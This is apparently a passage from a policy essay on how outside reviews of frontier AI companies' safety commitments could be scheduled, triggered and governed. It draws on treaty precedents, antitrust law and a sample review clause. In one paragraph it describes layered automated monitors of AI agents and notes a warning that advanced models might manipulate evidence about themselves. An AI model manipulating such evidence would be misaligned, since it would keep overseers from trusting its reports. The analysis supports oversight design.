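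Evaluators who spend years inside a company may also become reluctant to criticise it. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. The policy also rules out reviewers who have family or romantic relationships with its staff, or who live with them. These rules are easy enough to follow for a two-month review, but would be harder to maintain for evaluators who worked alongside staff every day. They also don't cover ordinary friendships. Replacing the evaluators regularly would reduce the problem, but each new team would have to learn how the company works.

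A monitoring system can also produce so many false alarms that people stop taking them seriously. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, ten of which break the rules. An automated monitor catches all ten but also flags 1% of the harmless actions. Staff would have to review about 10,000 alerts a day to find the ten violations, and after a week many staff would probably dismiss alerts without checking them.

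If a second, more careful monitor rejected 99% of the false alarms and kept all the real ones, staff would have about 110 alerts to check. Anthropic's 2024 plans for safeguards included a similar arrangement, in which a small model scans conversations quickly and a more capable one examines anything suspicious. The company now also aims to collect logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to analyse them. But the review then depends partly on AI systems, and Anthropic warns in its policy that advanced models might be able to manipulate the evidence about themselves.

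Even perfect continuous monitoring would not give the public an obvious time to decide anything. When Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, journalists, employees and legislators can all discuss the same document in the same week. If evaluators instead received data every day, the company might never face a particular day on which it had to defend its decisions. The problem would be worse if the monitoring were confidential, as the work of New START's commission was.

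Continuous review can also lead to constant renegotiation. Koremenos points out that if renegotiating took no money or effort, governments would do it every time they learned something new. But people need time to carry out a rule before they can judge it. The threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy was worded three different ways between February and July 2026. Each change may have been an improvement, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company is getting closer to a threshold whose definition keeps changing.

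### Triggers under the company's control

Triggers avoid much of this cost because a review starts only when there is a reason for one. Their main weakness is that the party under review often decides whether such a reason exists, as under Anthropic's policy and the EU code. An honest company can misjudge this, and a company about to release a profitable model has an incentive to decide that no review is needed.

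This kind of trigger can discourage a company from looking for problems, because managers may prefer not to run a test if a worrying result would start an expensive review. The EU code's yearly assessment helps guard against this.

A trigger can also miss gradual change. Suppose a review is required only when a new model is at least 50% more capable than the previous one, and a company releases five models in a row that each improve by 20%. No release triggers a review, although the fifth model is about two and a half times as capable as the one that preceded all five. Anthropic's policy largely avoids this problem by comparing a new model with all the models whose relevant risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly. Under that rule, if the company in the example had analysed only the original model, the third release would be 73% more capable than that model and should trigger a review.

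Clearer triggers leave less room for judgement. For its scheduled Risk Reports, Anthropic always counts a model as significantly riskier if the company uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An outsider with access to the company could check this more easily than a general claim about risk, although "large-scale" is somewhat vague. A limit based on effective compute would be more precise, but it could miss a model that became dangerous without much extra computing power.

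The more direct solution is to let the other parties start a review too, as in New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Competitors might abuse a similar right in an AI accord by demanding reviews just before a rival's product launch. The parties could discourage this by requiring evidence of a specific problem and limiting how many requests each party can make a year.

### Dividing the work

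A good review cycle would probably use monitoring to collect facts, triggers to deal with urgent changes, and fixed dates for political decisions. Suppose an AI company had agreed to the following arrangement:

- The company gives an outside evaluator a continuously updated list of the models its staff use, and reports each new one within five days.
- If a new model uses more than four times the effective compute of any model already reviewed, or if there is a serious incident, the evaluator publishes a review within 30 days.
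- Every 1 March, the company and the other parties decide whether to change the commitment.

If staff began using a much larger model on 16 July, the evaluator would know by 21 July and publish a review by 20 August. Under Anthropic's schedule, the public might have to wait until 14 February unless there were an off-cycle analysis. The evaluator could also make occasional surprise checks to confirm that the list was complete.

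The parties would not have to renegotiate the whole commitment in August, so they would have time to consult and prepare for March. But six months is a long time to leave a dangerous gap open. The review might therefore need to include a temporary safeguard until the parties met, such as a limit on what the new model could do inside the company.

Facts can't always be separated so neatly from political decisions. An evaluator can measure how fast a company's models are improving, but the company's 1.97-fold acceleration in August mattered mainly because its policy had set the threshold at 2. Choosing that number was a judgement about how much risk to accept. The evaluator should report the measurement even when it falls just below the threshold, so that the parties can reconsider the threshold at their next meeting.

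The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for dividing the work this way, because its failed review conferences did not stop inspections or updates to its lists of chemicals.

New START was more fragile because almost all of its parts depended on both governments' cooperation. Once Russia stopped cooperating, the United States had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. Outsiders can similarly test released AI models without the company's cooperation, but they have no good way to monitor models that companies use only internally.

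## The procedural rules a review needs

A review can start on time and still fail, for example because the company under review picked a lenient reviewer or one party blocked the report. Procedural rules can prevent many such failures, especially if the parties agree on them before anyone knows whom the rules will hurt.

### From the agenda to the right of reply

Every party should be able to put a subject on the agenda, as each side could under New START. Otherwise, the party with the most to hide may keep awkward subjects off it. The agenda and any draft decisions also need a deadline, so that nobody has to vote on a text they have barely read. At the 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), delegates received the last draft around midnight, as the conference was about to end.

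The parties then have to supply evidence in a common form, because reviewers can't easily compare reports if the parties answer different questions. WTO members report in an agreed format, which the review body can revise based on experience. Developing countries can get technical help with their reports, and a small AI developer might need similar help.

A reviewer that is chosen and paid by the company it reviews has a reason to be lenient if it hopes for more work. Anthropic therefore needs its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve its choice of reviewer. Reviewers also need a right of access, because otherwise a company could appoint a strict reviewer and withhold all the evidence. Of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, G42 made the strongest commitment to outside review. It promised yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework. Only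 xAI specified how much access outside reviewers would get, and it gave little other detail.

Confidentiality rules should stop a company from using claims of secrecy to hide a weak argument. Anthropic lets reviewers see almost everything, discloses each redaction in the public report and aims to give a brief reason for it. It also asks reviewers whether any redaction is material to their disagreements with the report. That may be the most useful question, because readers can't tell whether a redaction hides sensitive information or a flaw in the reasoning.

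A right of reply lets the party under review correct factual mistakes before they spread. METR, for instance, dropped one objection when it revised its review of Anthropic's February report. But the party should only be able to correct the facts and add its own view, because a right to approve the findings would let it veto them.

### How many parties have to agree

The decision rule determines whether one party can stop the others. Suppose six parties vote on a text, and each accepts it with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. Consensus needs all six:

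0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

If five votes are enough, the text also passes when exactly one party objects, which can happen in six ways:

0.95⁶ + 6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 97%

Consensus is much harder to reach in a large group. If each of 190 parties accepts with probability 0.99, about two object on average, and all 190 accept only about 15% of the time (0.99¹⁹⁰). For an even chance of consensus, each party would need to accept with probability of about 0.996.

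Real parties don't decide independently. Allies consult one another, and a single crisis can turn several governments against the same paragraph. Negotiators also rewrite a text until the objections disappear, and governments often accept passages they dislike. This may be why five of the eleven NPT conferences agreed on substance, although the treaty also had fewer parties in its early decades.

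Voting blocs can also remove the advantage of a five-of-six rule over consensus. If the six parties form three pairs that always vote together, and each pair accepts with probability 0.95, consensus succeeds 86% of the time. The five-of-six rule does no better, because objections come in pairs. A four-of-six rule would succeed about 99% of the time. The parties should therefore consider who is likely to vote together before choosing a rule. AI companies that share a large investor, for example, might object to the same things.

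States still insist on consensus because they fear losing a vote on their own security more than they value winning other votes. A majority also can't carry out a decision for the state it has outvoted. At an NPT conference, the states without nuclear weapons could outvote the five that have them, but could not dismantle their warheads. Consensus does not solve this problem either, and Chatham House argues that consensus becomes hard to sustain when powerful states think they can get more through bilateral pressure.

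Different steps can have different rules. A reviewer should be able to issue findings without a vote, just as the chair of a WTO review can summarise members' concerns without the consent of the government under review.

### Publication, responses and defaults

A fixed publication date prevents a company from burying bad findings. The White House Accord lacks this rule, so its auditors may report only to the companies' boards.

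The company should then have to respond to each finding. Otherwise, it can wait for the public to lose interest. Anthropic promises to investigate staff reports of possible breaches promptly and to correct any it confirms, but its policy contains no similar duty to answer outside reviewers. The WTO's rule is also weak, because ministers who receive the review documents need only "take note of them".

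Without a default outcome, parties that can't agree may argue about whether the commitment still exists. The NPT has avoided this since it became permanent in 1995.

The last rule concerns who can change the commitment or the interval between reviews. A company that controls both can postpone an embarrassing review or remove a promise it has broken. Anthropic lengthened its own testing interval in 2024, and may well have had good reasons. By contrast, WTO officials can postpone a trade policy review to coordinate it with separate consultations about a country's balance of payments, but by no more than 12 months.

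### Technical updates and weaker promises

The parties should be able to update a test without reopening the whole agreement, just as parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can update its lists of chemicals. Experts can usually judge whether a test still works, and an unrelated dispute should not stop them from replacing it.

A company could present a weaker promise as a technical update. In April 2026, Anthropic described a set of changes to its policy as "mostly clarificatory", although it also acknowledged in its changelog "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automated research. Both descriptions may be fair, but Anthropic was classifying its own changes. An outside reviewer could instead ask whether the new text permits anything that the old text prohibited. If it does, the change weakens the promise and should go through a slower procedure.

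This rule would catch substantive changes that look like editing. In February 2025, xAI committed to having external teams test its safeguards. By August, its framework said only that it might give outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some cases to "we may notify". SaferAI's researchers compared the versions and found no clear justification for the changes. They noted that xAI's internal practice might not have changed, but outsiders could not tell.

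A company should have to publish its reasons, give notice and answer outside comments before it weakens a promise. Published reasons let outsiders tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or giving up on something difficult. Notice gives staff, customers and governments time to object before the change takes effect, and makes it harder to relax a rule just before releasing a model that would have broken it. Outside comments may reveal consequences the company has missed. Anthropic gave its reasons for dropping its promise to pause, but its policy requires neither notice nor outside comment.

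Companies may promise less if they can't easily take a promise back. This is a strong argument against banning all weakening, but a weaker one against requiring an explanation and a waiting period. Suppose a company is considering ten new safety tests and expects two to prove useless, but doesn't know which. If it could never drop a test, it might promise only the three it was surest about. If it could drop a test after explaining why and waiting 90 days, the added burden of promising all ten would be little more than running two useless tests for an extra three months.

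A slower procedure may still discourage some promises. A company could label a new safeguard a six-month trial, which it could end without notice, and commit to the safeguard only if it worked. The procedure would be most likely to discourage companies that wanted to withdraw their promises quietly, and the public loses little if they promise less.

Anthropic has accepted part of this reasoning for its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it, but its main policy has no such rule.

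### What competitors may agree

Developers that write these rules together also have to consider competition law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a plain agreement among competitors to produce less as illegal, whatever its purpose. For other kinds of cooperation, they usually weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts two ways of describing a safety accord. Companies that agree to slow down together could be restricting output. Companies that agree to invest jointly in safety research, while each sets its own timetable, are in a much better position. Dario Amodei's September proposal was close to the boundary between the two. He suggested that companies agree on checkpoints and on the safety conditions that a model with a certain dangerous ability would have to meet before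 its developer continued. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim the companies agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The main evidence the report mentions is that the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published. That evidence seems weak, since people can endorse an essay without agreeing to do anything. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* compares this to four carmakers that each decide to add a safety feature before launching their next car. It would be different if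 they agreed not to build a faster car for several years.

Lawyers disagree about how far a safety motive helps under antitrust law. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doubts that regulators may weigh safety against lost competition, citing a Supreme Court decision on professional engineers. Most of the experts surveyed opposed a special exemption for AI companies, but many wanted guidance from the authorities.

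Officials have taken a similar view. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*), meaning that large developers could use both to keep out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with concerns, but said on 17 September that none had asked (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

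The existing guidance covers only part of what an accord might contain. A 2014 policy statement reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks, and Woodward was considering an update for AI. Developers could probably exchange warnings about dangerous model behaviour on similar terms, but the statement does not settle whether they may coordinate release dates. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that officials asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026, and that work on the guidelines was still under way in July.

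Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Such a letter would be worth having before six developers signed an agreement. It would not stop customers from suing, though a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive.

According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because they had worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A safety accord should therefore set a minimum and leave every company free to exceed it.

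### A review clause for six developers

Suppose six developers agree to test each new model for dangerous abilities before their staff start using it. To reduce the legal risk, each company decides for itself what to do about the results. Their accord could contain the following review clause:

1. The yearly review opens on 1 March. Any party or the reviewer may add a subject until 1 February, and after that only because of a new incident.
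2. By 1 February, each party sends the reviewer a report on the common form. It lists every model that staff used in the past calendar year, the dates and results of the tests, and every known breach of the accord.
3. Three trustees with no financial interest in any party appoint the reviewer for three years and set its budget. The parties pay in advance, in proportion to their revenue.
4. Each party gives the reviewer the records, systems and staff it asks for within ten working days. A party may refuse only what the law forbids it to share.
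5. The reviewer keeps trade secrets and dangerous details from the public and the other parties. It discloses each redaction, the reason for it and whether it affects the conclusions.
6. Each party has 14 days to answer draft findings about itself. The reviewer publishes the answer but decides on the findings alone.
7. The reviewer publishes its report by 31 May. Where a party has not supplied the evidence, the reviewer names it and marks its promise "not confirmed".
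8. Within 60 days of publication, each party publishes what it will do about each finding, or why it disagrees.
9. The reviewer may update the tests after 30 days of public comment, unless two parties object. Any other change, including a change to this clause or its dates, needs five of the six votes.
10. A change that permits something the old text prohibited always needs five votes, published reasons, 90 days' notice and an answer to outside comments. It does not apply to models already in testing. The reviewer decides which changes are of this kind.
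11. Every third year, the parties vote on renewal, which needs five votes. If the vote fails, the existing terms continue and the parties vote again a year later. Any party may leave after 12 months' public notice.
12. Each party decides for itself when to release a model, and may always do more than the accord requires. Other developers may join on the same terms.

### Three tests of the clause

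Suppose one company sends its report on 20 April 2027, eleven weeks late, and the reviewer has no time to check it. To avoid delaying the whole review, the reviewer publishes its findings on the other five companies on 31 May and marks the late company's promise "not confirmed". The late company then has until 30 July to explain itself.

However, a company that had used an untested model might prefer "not confirmed" to a finding that it broke its commitment, and so could submit its report late on purpose every year. The reviewer can limit this by requesting the records directly in March under the access rule. The parties could also agree to treat a second late report in a row as a breach.

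In another year, the reviewer asks a company on 10 March for the test records of a model that only its staff use. The company refuses, claiming that a government contract forbids it to share them. The clause allows a refusal on legal grounds, but nobody has the power to decide whether the claim is true. The clause would be better if it required the trustees to appoint a lawyer with the necessary security clearance to read the contract.

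If the company refuses, the reviewer can only report the refusal, and staff can keep using the model. Publicity may be enough if large customers insist on a confirmed result. If the other five companies jointly refused to do business with the sixth, they could face an antitrust claim, so the government is better placed to impose a penalty. Even with the access rule, the reviewer can't learn of a model that the company left off its list unless an employee speaks up or the reviewer finds traces of it.

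At the first renewal vote, one company wants shorter tests and votes no. The other five vote yes, so the accord continues and the company gains no bargaining power. If a second company with the same main investor also votes no, the renewal fails. The existing terms still stay in force for everyone, so the vote mainly makes each company take a public position.

Whatever the voting rule, the company that voted no can still leave after a year. If it is the market leader, its competitors may decide that they can't afford the tests either and give notice too.

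Another weakness of the clause is that five companies that all find a test expensive can vote to drop it, as long as they publish their reasons and wait 90 days. The trustees could have a veto over such changes, but some companies would then probably refuse to sign.

More seriously, a company can test a model, discover that it is dangerous, let its staff use it anyway and still comply with the accord. The six developers left out a duty to stop because a joint promise to hold back models might be illegal. Each developer could make such a promise separately, but could then also withdraw it alone. A law could require all developers to stop, including those that never joined the accord.
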